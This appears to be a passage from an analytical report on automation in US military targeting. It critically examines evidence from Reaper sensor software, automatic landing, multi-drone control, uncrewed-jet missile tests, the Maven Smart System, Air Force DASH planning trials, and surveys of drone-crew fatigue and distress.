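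Automating those looks would save time when there are many ships or vehicles to check. But an operator learns about a scene while zooming in on it. An operator zooming in on a pick-up may notice children in the yard beside it, but would have to look for them if the software supplied the finished close-up. The software would therefore influence the evidence used to choose a target, even if it never made the choice itself.

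Duchene also wanted crews to be able to correct the software quickly. If an algorithm failed, an operator might eventually have it repaired, load the new version and adjust it during the flight. This would help when a detector keeps marking irrigation pipes as rockets, but it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which requires testers to check that a software change has not weakened critical safety features. A retrained detector that stops marking pipes may also stop marking some rockets, and a crew has no way to find out during a mission. The crew could avoid most of this problem by switching off only the faulty label and leaving the retraining to people on the ground.

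Irwin expected the AI tools a few years after 2026, but Duchene later gave the last quarter of 2025 as the date for the smart sensor. It is unclear whether the Marines received it then. HigherGov's *Marine Group 5 UAS Series*, a summary of the Navy's budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists Smart Sensor as part of an electronic warfare kit that also includes a pod and a workstation for processing intelligence. The workstation suggests that people on the ground would still handle much of the output, although CDAO had presented the "Brain" as able to report without them. HigherGov's *Unmanned Aerial System* reports that the main development of the electronic warfare equipment was finished and that spending was shifting to procurement. The same budget paid for developmental and operational tests, so some of the most informative trials were still to come when the Navy wrote it.

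### Automatic take-off and landing

Landing is the best-tested automated task on these aircraft. Breaking Defense's *The MQ-9 You Don't Know*, a sponsored report from about 2020 that relays the manufacturer's claims, cites 119,000 automatic take-offs and landings over nearly two decades.

In June 2020 General Atomics demonstrated new abilities for the Reaper to land at an alternate airfield that had no ground control station, cope with stronger crosswinds and touch down at a higher weight. In late 2018, flight tests for Britain's version of the MQ-9B had already combined checks from a laptop, taxiing by satellite, and automatic take-off and landing.

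Later flights suggest that the job no longer needs a highly experienced pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in July 2023 student operators at a base in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two MQ-9s in North Dakota, using only satellite connections.

The total of 119,000 uses is impressive, but it comes without the number of crashes, hard landings or cases in which a person had to step in, so it does not show how safe the system is. It may also combine several types of aircraft and versions of the software. Such a record can still be informative for landing, because the runway does not move, a bad landing is obvious within seconds, and engineers can correct the cause before the next flight. A mistaken identification can stay hidden for much longer, so a good landing record gives little reason to trust the same aircraft to identify targets.

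Automatic landing does affect targeting indirectly. A pilot who no longer has to concentrate on each landing can more easily look after several aircraft.

### One crew, several Reapers

General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, claims that one pilot could manage six of the aircraft, but only on "benign, routine missions". According to Breaking Defense, the company was developing a program called Multi-Mission Control with Air Force Special Operations Command, and planned flight tests and an operational assessment over the following two years.

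Under the fan-out formula, one pilot can handle six aircraft only if each can go without attention for about five times as long as a check takes. If a check takes two minutes, each aircraft must manage alone for ten, or for about 15 if the pilot is to be busy no more than 70% of the time. An aircraft circling over the sea can probably go that long without attention, but one with a possible target in view cannot.

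The claim about six aircraft concerns the pilot. A person or an automated system must still watch the video from six cameras, and most of the experienced operators in the Israeli simulator experiments could not cope with three unrelated scenes.

The program is attractive partly because of its expected savings, which General Atomics estimated at about $700 million over its lifetime. But pilots are only a small part of the staff. By the Guardian's figures, one round-the-clock patrol needs 72 people, of whom ten are pilots. Six patrols would need 432 people, including 60 pilots. If ten pilots could cover all six and nothing else changed, the total would fall by about 12%, to 382. Most of the remaining people operate cameras or analyse what the aircraft collects. An air force that wants larger savings will therefore be inclined to automate their work, which affects the choice of targets much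 more than flying does.

The special operations command tried a smaller version in the air. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a standard crew of one pilot and one sensor operator from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three MQ-9s for about 30 minutes on 6 December 2023. Crews launched and landed the aircraft from ordinary ground stations. In between, the trial crew used new software to take control of each aircraft, move its orbit and make it climb and descend. The aim was to hand over the aircraft and perform basic control of them and their sensors, as on a typical surveillance mission.

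The trial showed that the new software could connect one crew to three real Reapers, which no simulator could show. The trial demanded little of the crew. If each aircraft could circle unattended for 20 minutes, the crew would need to check each one only once or twice in a half-hour session. The published account does not mention a search for a target, an unexpected fault or two aircraft needing attention at once, the situations in which operators in the simulators fell behind.

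Major Lindsay Scott, who led the command's work on autonomy, said the team accomplished "many of our objectives" and noted that operators were using the system for the first time. *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, the official account by Givens, is more confident and says the year's demonstrations "validated" many of the planned capabilities. "Demonstrated" would be more accurate for a flight of this length. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024) also highlights the simultaneous control of three aircraft.

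Six days later, the same wing launched two smaller drones, Altius-600s, from an MQ-9. This time it added a crew member to control them, but the command's long-term plan is for single crews to control whole formations of different aircraft from temporary sites. Its commander complained that keeping one MQ-9 patrol in the air takes more than 150 people. A further demonstration, planned for the summer of 2024, was to add autonomous behaviours and pass control to troops on the ground.

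Passing control to troops could shorten the conversation between those who need an attack and those who carry it out. It could also remove a check, because a distant crew that has watched a compound for hours may notice something that soldiers under fire miss.

### Missile shots from uncrewed jets

The newest flight tests involve weapons. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with its fighters. The two models so far, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, each fired their first missile in 2026.

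The YFQ-44A went first, in a test over the Mojave Desert that the Air Force announced on 15 July. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the preparation. Crews first flew the aircraft with inert missiles attached to check how it handled. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The aircraft launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use against other aircraft, only after these steps.

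An Anduril statement in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* describes the division of labour most clearly. The aircraft took off, the company's software received a target track, and an operator tasked the aircraft with engaging. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reports, citing the Air Force, that a human operator authorised the launch and that the aircraft may not use weapons independently. Edwards Air Force Base's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* also stresses human oversight of the release. These accounts identify the operator's role but not the operator's rank or what was on the screen.

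In this test, a person authorised the attack and the machine carried it out. Under the Pentagon's directive, the machine would be a semi-autonomous weapon, provided the operator selected the target.

*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target was digital, meaning that it existed only as data. *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (TechNews, 2026) quotes the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, as saying that the missile locked onto its target and tracked it. It is unclear how the missile could track a digital target. It may have steered by simulated position reports, but the Air Force withheld further details for security reasons.

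A digital target suits a first shot because it is safe and testers can place it anywhere. But its track was supplied, so nobody had to find the target, identify it or distinguish it from an airliner. The test therefore mainly exercised *engage*, the fifth of the six steps in the targeting cycle.

The YFQ-42A followed in November. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, places the launch over the Navy's China Lake range, and Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that this target was digital as well. The main novelty was that the missile came out of a bay inside the aircraft, which helps keep the jet hard to see on radar. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights had again checked that the aircraft executed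 operator commands precisely.

That check is important, but it tests only whether the aircraft fires exactly when the operator commands it to. An aircraft that passes would also carry out an operator's mistaken command to fire.

Rogoway's report links to accounts of similar shots by Turkey's Kizilelma, which shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which fired an AIM-120. Destroying a real aerial target is stronger evidence that the missile and its guidance work than firing at a digital one. It provides little evidence about target identification, since everyone on a test range normally knows which aircraft is the target.

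General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered relative of the Reaper, has mainly been used to test how aircraft work together. In one exercise the company describes, two Avengers combined detections from their infrared pods and sent the result to a command centre on their own. In another, an Avenger paired with a virtual drone to search for and follow a target. Particle's *Air Force CCA Program Enters Weapons Testing as F-22–Drone Teaming Advances* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that an F-22 pilot gave an MQ-20 commands in real time.

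Other companies have tested the same division of work, in which a person chooses the target and the aircraft fights it. Defense and Munitions describes flights by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa in which a person aboard a training jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets. The two jets then worked together to defeat two mock enemies with simulated weapons. The arrangement resembles the one in Visser's scenarios. It suits air combat, where the hard part is often the flying, better than a Reaper strike, where the hard part is identifying the target.

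The Air Force had already ordered both American jets into production when it announced the YFQ-42A's shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the service wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The service is buying the software that directs the mission separately, from a pool of six companies, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that software from Collins Aerospace has begun flying on the YFQ-42 and software from Shield AI on the YFQ-44.

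This competition should make it easier to replace bad software. It also limits how far the July shot's results apply to the aircraft that eventually enters service, which may carry a different company's program. Even with the same airframe and missile, a new program could misread a command or show a target differently on the operator's display, so each combination of airframe, missile and software needs its own tests.

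The contracts tie part of the companies' pay to feedback from operators, which gives the companies a reason to build displays that operators like using. But operators can judge only what they notice, and they may find a program that misses targets more pleasant to work with than one that often interrupts them.

### How many successes are enough

A single successful flight proves that something is possible. It reveals very little about how often the thing will fail, and the reason is simple probability. If a system fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is

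**(1 − p)ⁿ**

A missile launch system that fails 19 times out of 20 would still pass a single test one time in 20. The usual statistical standard allows a 5% chance of error, so one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The table shows how many successes in a row are needed to rule out lower failure rates, assuming that the attempts are independent and similar.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Successes needed, with no failures |
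|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Engineers also have other evidence about missile shots, because the AIM-120 has been in service for decades and ground tests and inert flights precede each launch. The record is much shorter for the new parts of the system, such as the link between the operator and an uncrewed jet. By contrast, if none of the 119,000 automatic take-offs and landings had failed, the failure rate would probably be below one in 40,000. Each failure would raise that upper estimate.

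Sensing failures are harder to count, because when the software misses a truck, the ground station has no record of it. Testers therefore have to know what was on the road. They can place vehicles there themselves, some carrying mock rockets and others carrying pipes, and keep all the video, including the parts the software would normally discard.

Flight tests also need a second crew that does the same job without the software. Suppose 20 of 200 vehicles carry mock rockets, and a crew using the software finds 18 of them but also reports six harmless vehicles. The testers could truthfully announce a 90% detection rate in a press release. If the crew without the software finds 17 and reports two harmless vehicles, the crew with the software has found one more target but made four more false reports. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens next to the vehicles reported by mistake.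 Without the second crew, nobody would know that false reports had increased.

For a fair comparison, half the crews should work by hand first and half should start with the software, because practice could otherwise explain the improvement. Several crews should take part, because one may be better than another. A test of multi-aircraft control would compare one crew operating three Reapers with three crews operating one each, over a whole shift.

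## Exercises with AI aids for the staff who choose targets

A Reaper with no detection software aboard can still attack a target that software found. Staff at American headquarters now use programs that search for targets, rank them, and propose an aircraft and a weapon for each. If one of these programs identifies the white pick-up as a target, the crew may first hear of the truck when they receive an assignment giving its position, a description and the missile to use.

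A representative of Palantir, the software company behind the main American program, told Janes that the software can send a message over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot is still in the loop, but has seen none of the work that led to the target and has little basis for refusing.

A Reaper crew can check a target more easily than the pilot of a fast jet can, because it can circle for hours and look for itself, but it will do so only if it has time and thinks checking is part of its job. Barnes already considered Reaper crews too ready to take direction from outside staff, and a target probably looks more settled to them when it comes with a rank and a recommended weapon than when they are asked to assess it.

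### From labelling video to proposing strikes

The program grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor. Maven was originally meant to help analysts sift drone footage, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, an academic website. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

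Cukor wanted to link intelligence more closely to attacks, and found willing partners in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tried each version, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of military headquarters, had licences for it.

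"Maven" now refers to a whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in pictures. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which staff see and act on those models' results. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a permanent part of the Pentagon's budget.

### From sensor data to a proposed aircraft

The system first puts data from many sources on one map. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst then has to confirm or correct the label.

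To nominate a target, the software compares the detection with other information, including military intelligence databases (Defense One, 2026). For example, if an Iranian mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed their house, the software can link that post to a satellite's detection of military radio signals, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a report in The Economist.

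For the pick-up, the software might combine the boxed video image, a phone signal and a file that lists the compound as a rocket store. But if another analyst wrote that file after mistaking the same irrigation pipes for rockets in an earlier drone video, the software has counted one mistake twice. The analyst using the software would have to open the file to find out.

Next, the user selects the target and asks what could strike it. A recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the factors the user can compare, and Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds weapons load and the position of friendly troops. These factors determine who can hit the truck soonest and with what, so a jet six minutes away could rank above a Reaper twenty minutes away, even though the Reaper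 could watch the truck for an hour before anyone had to decide.

The request then goes through the chain of command on the same system. After approval, the user can order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow and sometimes introduced errors, but more people saw the target, and any of them might have asked about the pipes.

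Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can answer questions about the data, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also concludes that the system can speed up decisions without lowering the quality of analysis, but it gives no before-and-after error rates to support this.

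### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The most widely repeated figure about Maven comes from Probasco's 2024 paper. Using Maven, roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed people who had worked on the system and watched one exercise in June 2023. The paper does not define "performance" or give a source for the comparison.

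Air Force records from 2003 suggest a different comparison. The cell that handled urgent targets had a "25-person team", according to Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, which the Air Force published during the invasion. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the Air Force's official count of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people for the entire air operations centre. The figure of 2,000 therefore probably describes the whole centre, which planned and directed more than 41,000 flights in 30 days, including those by tankers and transport aircraft.

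If the corps's 20 people did the work of the 25, the saving was more than a fifth, because the 25 also relied on intelligence staff elsewhere in the centre and in the United States. Nobody has published how many there were, but the total for 2003 lies somewhere between 25 and 2,000. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work on Maven at the corps, has given a smaller saving than Probasco. According to Hvylya, he said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, which would mean 200 people instead of 2,000.

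The two groups also did different work. The corps was mainly directing artillery and missiles in an exercise, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the planning of air attacks "significantly more complex". They still use the 20-to-2,000 comparison as the standard for what AI could do elsewhere. The corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

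Army leaders hope that a firing unit will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. With 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people have to look. This may be enough time to dismiss an obvious tractor, but it is not enough to work out what is in the back of a pick-up truck.

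### The war with Iran

The United States used the system heavily against Iran in 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. CSIS writes that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well the system had performed.

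The tenfold claim depends on what one counts. In 2003, without Maven, aircraft and missiles struck 19,898 aim points in Iraq in 30 days, or about 660 a day. The number of targets was lower, because one target can have several aim points. Most of the aim points came from close support of troops or from pilots searching an assigned area, which needs less central planning. Excluding them lowers the 2003 figure to about 144 aim points a day. The first day against Iran looks like a modest or a very large increase over 2003, depending on which count is used.

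The pace of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and bombs are available and how many targets staff prepared before the war. In Iran's case, they had years to prepare. Bad strikes also count toward the pace. Klare cites a New York Times report that investigators found the United States responsible for bombing a primary school in Minab on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, wrote in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that statement doesn't specify how long they had to consider each strike.

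### Experiment 3

The organisers of a trial know what every object in the scenario really is, so they can measure mistakes that would be hard to detect in war. The US Air Force runs many of these trials through the 805th Combat Training Squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Most of the public detail comes from releases by Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs office. They are first-hand accounts, but they are meant to present the work favourably.

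In 2024 the squadron used Maven in its process for attacking targets that emerge during the day, to test whether it improved speed, scale and accuracy, according to the Pentagon's media service DVIDS. Experiment 3 followed on 4–13 June 2025. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*, describes an application, built under the Maven Smart System, that gave targeting teams recommendations in real time. The operators worked out their own courses of action without relying on it, and observers compared these with its recommendations. Captain Abby Brown, the lead planner, said the team designed the scenario to focus "less on quantity and more on the accuracy" of the recommendations.

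Having operators form their own plan first is a good design because it gives evaluators something to compare, and because people in the laboratory experiments on machine advice often changed a correct answer after seeing a wrong one. But the Air Force published no scores. Henley writes that the differences between the two sets of plans highlighted human strengths such as intuition and experience, but evaluators can't tell from a difference alone which plan was better. If the machine recommended attacking the pick-up and the operators recommended waiting, evaluators would still have to look up whether the truck was carrying rockets.

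### The DASH trials

The same squadron hosts a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial, software companies and a military team build tools for one part of the planning process. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from consoles, then use the tools in simulated combat. These managers are not drone crews, but a drone crew could receive orders from this kind of planning.

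The first trial took place in April 2025 with American and Canadian personnel. Battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield, whether attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked first without the tools and then with them, in similar but not identical scenarios. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools, which produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about the same error rate. Some of the speed gain may have come from practice, since everyone used the tools second.

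DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

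Published estimates of the gain in speed range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave the lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. The software was therefore about 120 times faster for the whole batch, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gets 400 by comparing the time per plan. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the results.

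Checking the tools' solutions could take considerable time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 300 solutions at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes. In practice, people would look at only the top few, so the software's ranking would largely determine which one they chose. DefenseScoop reports that the tools often included reasons for their rankings, which made the battle managers more confident. That confidence does not show whether the reasons also helped them spot bad recommendations.

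Some of the software's plans were bad. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said that a plan might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. A tired officer could easily miss this because the rest of the plan looks right. Claude blamed such errors partly on developers having only two weeks to write the software, and expected later versions to do better.

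In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. They typically took 19 minutes to generate courses of action, of which 48% were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

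Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data and spreadsheets beforehand so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and they covered only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

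The comparison is also between the best tool and typical people. The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human team. It also did not publish how many plans a person working with a tool got right, although it intends to use the tools this way.

| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can and may be done about an object | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors on par with human errors |
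| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to an identified target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | On par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a course of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

The Air Force itself judged the plans in DASH 3, and its research laboratory collected the performance data in DASH 2. This is understandable, since few outsiders could tell whether an air plan is workable. But Henley does not report whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Hiding this from them would have taken little effort and made the 97% figure more convincing.

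Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the target was the right one. A plan is workable if the aircraft has the fuel, the weapon suits the target and the tankers are in place. A plan to destroy the farmers' truck with the right missile from the nearest Reaper could pass all these checks. DASH 1 did include rules of engagement among its constraints, but DASH 2 began with targets that were already identified, and identifying the target is the part of a Reaper strike that most often takes hours.

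In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions in one trial, in which one company's tool passed its results to another's. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports that the military participants also acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve the software but is a poor way to grade it, because the evaluators had helped to shape the product they were judging. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that laboratory software scored the runs in real time in a further trial in July. Automated scoring removes some of the human bias, though Henley gives no figures and the software measured how the process ran.

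### What happens to the saved time

Supporters argue that these tools give people time for the judgements that matter. Cukor has said that before Maven, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, an analyst could use that time to find out who is in a truck, ask for a second source or wait for children to leave a yard. After DASH 1, Colonel Jonathan Zall told Breaking Defense that AI frees operators for decisions "that require moral judgement" (*AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*).

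The opposing argument is that commanders will use the time saved to take on more targets, and the programme's own leaders provide much of the evidence. After DASH 2, Ohlund welcomed the option to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". In the May 2026 trial, Captain Adam Sochia said that the team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. That is about ten minutes each. The team could instead have done one job and used the remaining 45 minutes or so to check it, but nobody describes doing that.

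Speed in a single urgent attack is also not entirely new. Orban reports that in 2003 the 25-person cell could already get support to special forces within two or three minutes. The software mainly adds the ability to handle many targets at once, and commanders will very likely use it that way. In a large war they may have good reason to, because a missile launcher that staff have no time to deal with can keep firing.

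The Air Force's language is changing along with the work. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a person on the loop as someone who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made all the recommendations and put them in order. Under the usual definitions, that person is still in the loop because nothing happens without approval. Ohlund's description does reflect how much of the decision has moved to the computer before the person acts.

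A team can work through more targets without checking each one less thoroughly. In this invented example, a team has 600 minutes of working time. Without software, it spends 40 minutes assembling the information on each target and 20 minutes examining it. Software cuts the assembly time to 4 minutes.

| How the team uses the software | Targets | Minutes examining each |
|---|---:|---:|
| No software | 10 | 20 |
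| Same number of targets | 10 | 56 |
| Same examination of each target | 25 | 20 |
| As many targets as possible | 50 | 8 |

An air force could truthfully describe any of the last three rows as faster targeting with a human making the final decision. For outsiders to tell them apart, it would have to publish both how many targets a team handled in a shift and how long people spent examining each one. Staff do much of the work inside one system, so its logs could probably supply rough timings, which would have to cover dismissed targets as well as attacked ones.

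Evaluators would also need to plant errors, such as pipes labelled as rockets, and count how many the team caught, because the number of minutes spent checking doesn't show whether the checking works. They should repeat the test with the same software under two orders, one to process a fixed number of targets and one to process as many as possible. If the team caught the errors under the first order but missed them under the second, the cause would be the commander's demand for targets, which better software might not fix.

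In a real campaign, the corresponding measures are the rate and total number of mistaken strikes, which can move in opposite directions. If 2 of 20 strikes are mistaken without the software and 4 of 100 with it, the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but twice as many strikes hit the wrong people.

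## Studies of drone crews at work

A crew's care in checking a target depends partly on how tired it is, and trials that last an hour or two can't reproduce the fatigue of regular shifts. Researchers have studied working crews through surveys, tests before and after shifts, fieldwork and accident reports. This evidence explains a lot about what wears crews down, but it rarely records whether they identified a target correctly. Most of it is also older than the software that now searches video aboard some Reapers.

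### Tired crews

The most detailed measurements come from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where Thompson, Lopez and colleagues tested 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff before and after their shifts in April and May 2005 (*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, 2006). The crews were flying the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, over Iraq and Afghanistan. Nearly 55% of those tested had symptoms that might qualify as a shift-work sleep disorder.

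On a reaction test, responses slowed by about 11% over a shift, and the slowest tenth of responses slowed by about 18%. The 11% slowing amounts to a few hundredths of a second, far less than the satellite delay. It matters more as a possible sign of failing attention, but the evidence for that is mixed because the number of lapses did not clearly rise. In a simulated flying task, pilots' airspeed errors nearly tripled after a shift, while their altitude errors shrank slightly.

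Boredom was common, with 92% of the pilots and 62% of the sensor operators rating theirs as moderate or worse. The autopilot did most of the pilots' flying, while the sensor operators still had to point a camera, which may explain the gap. If so, software that points the camera could make the sensor operators' job as dull as the pilots'. This is tentative, because the sample was small and a statistical test showed no clear link between boredom and crew position. People who found the work more boring tended to react more slowly.

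The squadron then moved its pilots from weekly to monthly shift changes. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 of its pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 and found that fatigue had not improved (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue*, 2008). About 41% reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep at the controls during a boring period. The researchers had not validated that question, but nearly half the crew members scored high enough on a standard sleepiness scale to raise concerns about their work.

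Tvaryanas and colleagues simulated four shift schedules and found none better than the one the squadron already used. They concluded that the main problem was a shortage of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, but the Air Force required 12.

### Distress and its causes

The US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine has surveyed crews repeatedly. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compared 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members who answered in 2012 (an estimated 49% of those asked) with 670 who answered in 2010 (39%). The share reporting high distress fell from about 20% to 11%. The share with high scores for symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder fell from 5% to just under 2%, compared with 12–17% among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

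Part of the improvement may be real, because between the surveys the Air Force had given some units psychologists with security clearances, and some commanders had made shifts more predictable. But the researchers had also switched from paper forms handed out at group meetings to an anonymous web survey.

Working hours do not explain the drop in distress. The share on evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%, and slightly more people worked over 50 hours a week. In the 2012 data, working such shifts and working such long weeks each roughly doubled the odds of high distress. Fewer people had been in the job for more than two years, which should have lowered distress, but probably not by enough to halve it.

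Half the crews did not answer the 2012 survey, and they may have differed from those who did. If nonrespondents were twice as likely as respondents to be highly distressed, the rate across all crews would be about 16%.

Crews named staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress, and none listed combat. An earlier Air Force survey, which Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises, found high stress in 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots and 41% of sensor operators. The causes were similar, but also included the "mind numbing" task of staying alert for hours.

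Killing could still distress crews more than these answers suggest. The 2012 survey asked crew members for their top three sources of stress, which favours daily irritations over rare events. A crew member who has thought about one strike for years might still list night shifts first.

Other studies partly support the emphasis on working conditions. Live Science's *Drone Wars* reports clinical distress in 17% of Predator and Reaper operators and 25% of those flying the unarmed Global Hawk, so carrying weapons can't be the main cause. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators in the United States Air Force* reports no current case of PTSD caused by remote warfare among 85 pilots and sensor operators from two squadrons, based on clinical interviews as well as questionnaires.

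The figures vary with the measure, however. Nelson, a Stanford researcher, cites another Air Force survey in which 6.2% of drone operators met the symptom criteria for PTSD. A more recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact on post-traumatic stress disorder in military personnel*, reports preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes have more burnout and moral distress than crews who only watch, though their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar. General distress may therefore depend mostly on hours and staffing, and guilt more on what a person has helped to do.

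### Watching someone before a strike

A contractor who worked with a Reaper crew, quoted by The Intercept (2021), described watching a wanted man play football with his son. The crew waited until the man was far from home, killed him without harming anyone else, and then watched his family mourn. The contractor would do the same again, but couldn't help thinking that the strike would turn the boy into a terrorist.

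Watching the man for so long distressed the crew, but it also let them choose a place to strike away from his family. Software that sent only short clips of his car would have spared them much of this distress. They might also not have learned that he had a son, or when the boy was usually with him.

Rauch and Ansari, in *Drone Pilots*, studied Air Force drone personnel partly through their personal diaries. They describe a closeness despite physical distance, and write that the technology has disrupted the moral meaning of the work. Diaries can record doubts that a stress questionnaire does not cover, although people who keep and share diaries may not be typical.

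According to *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, only a handful of drone pilots and sensor operators have spoken openly about their work, and security rules forbid crews to discuss its details. In *The Drone Interface*, Edney-Browne (2020) studied veterans of the US programme and Afghans who had lived under the drones. Veterans can speak more freely than serving crews, but they describe older equipment.

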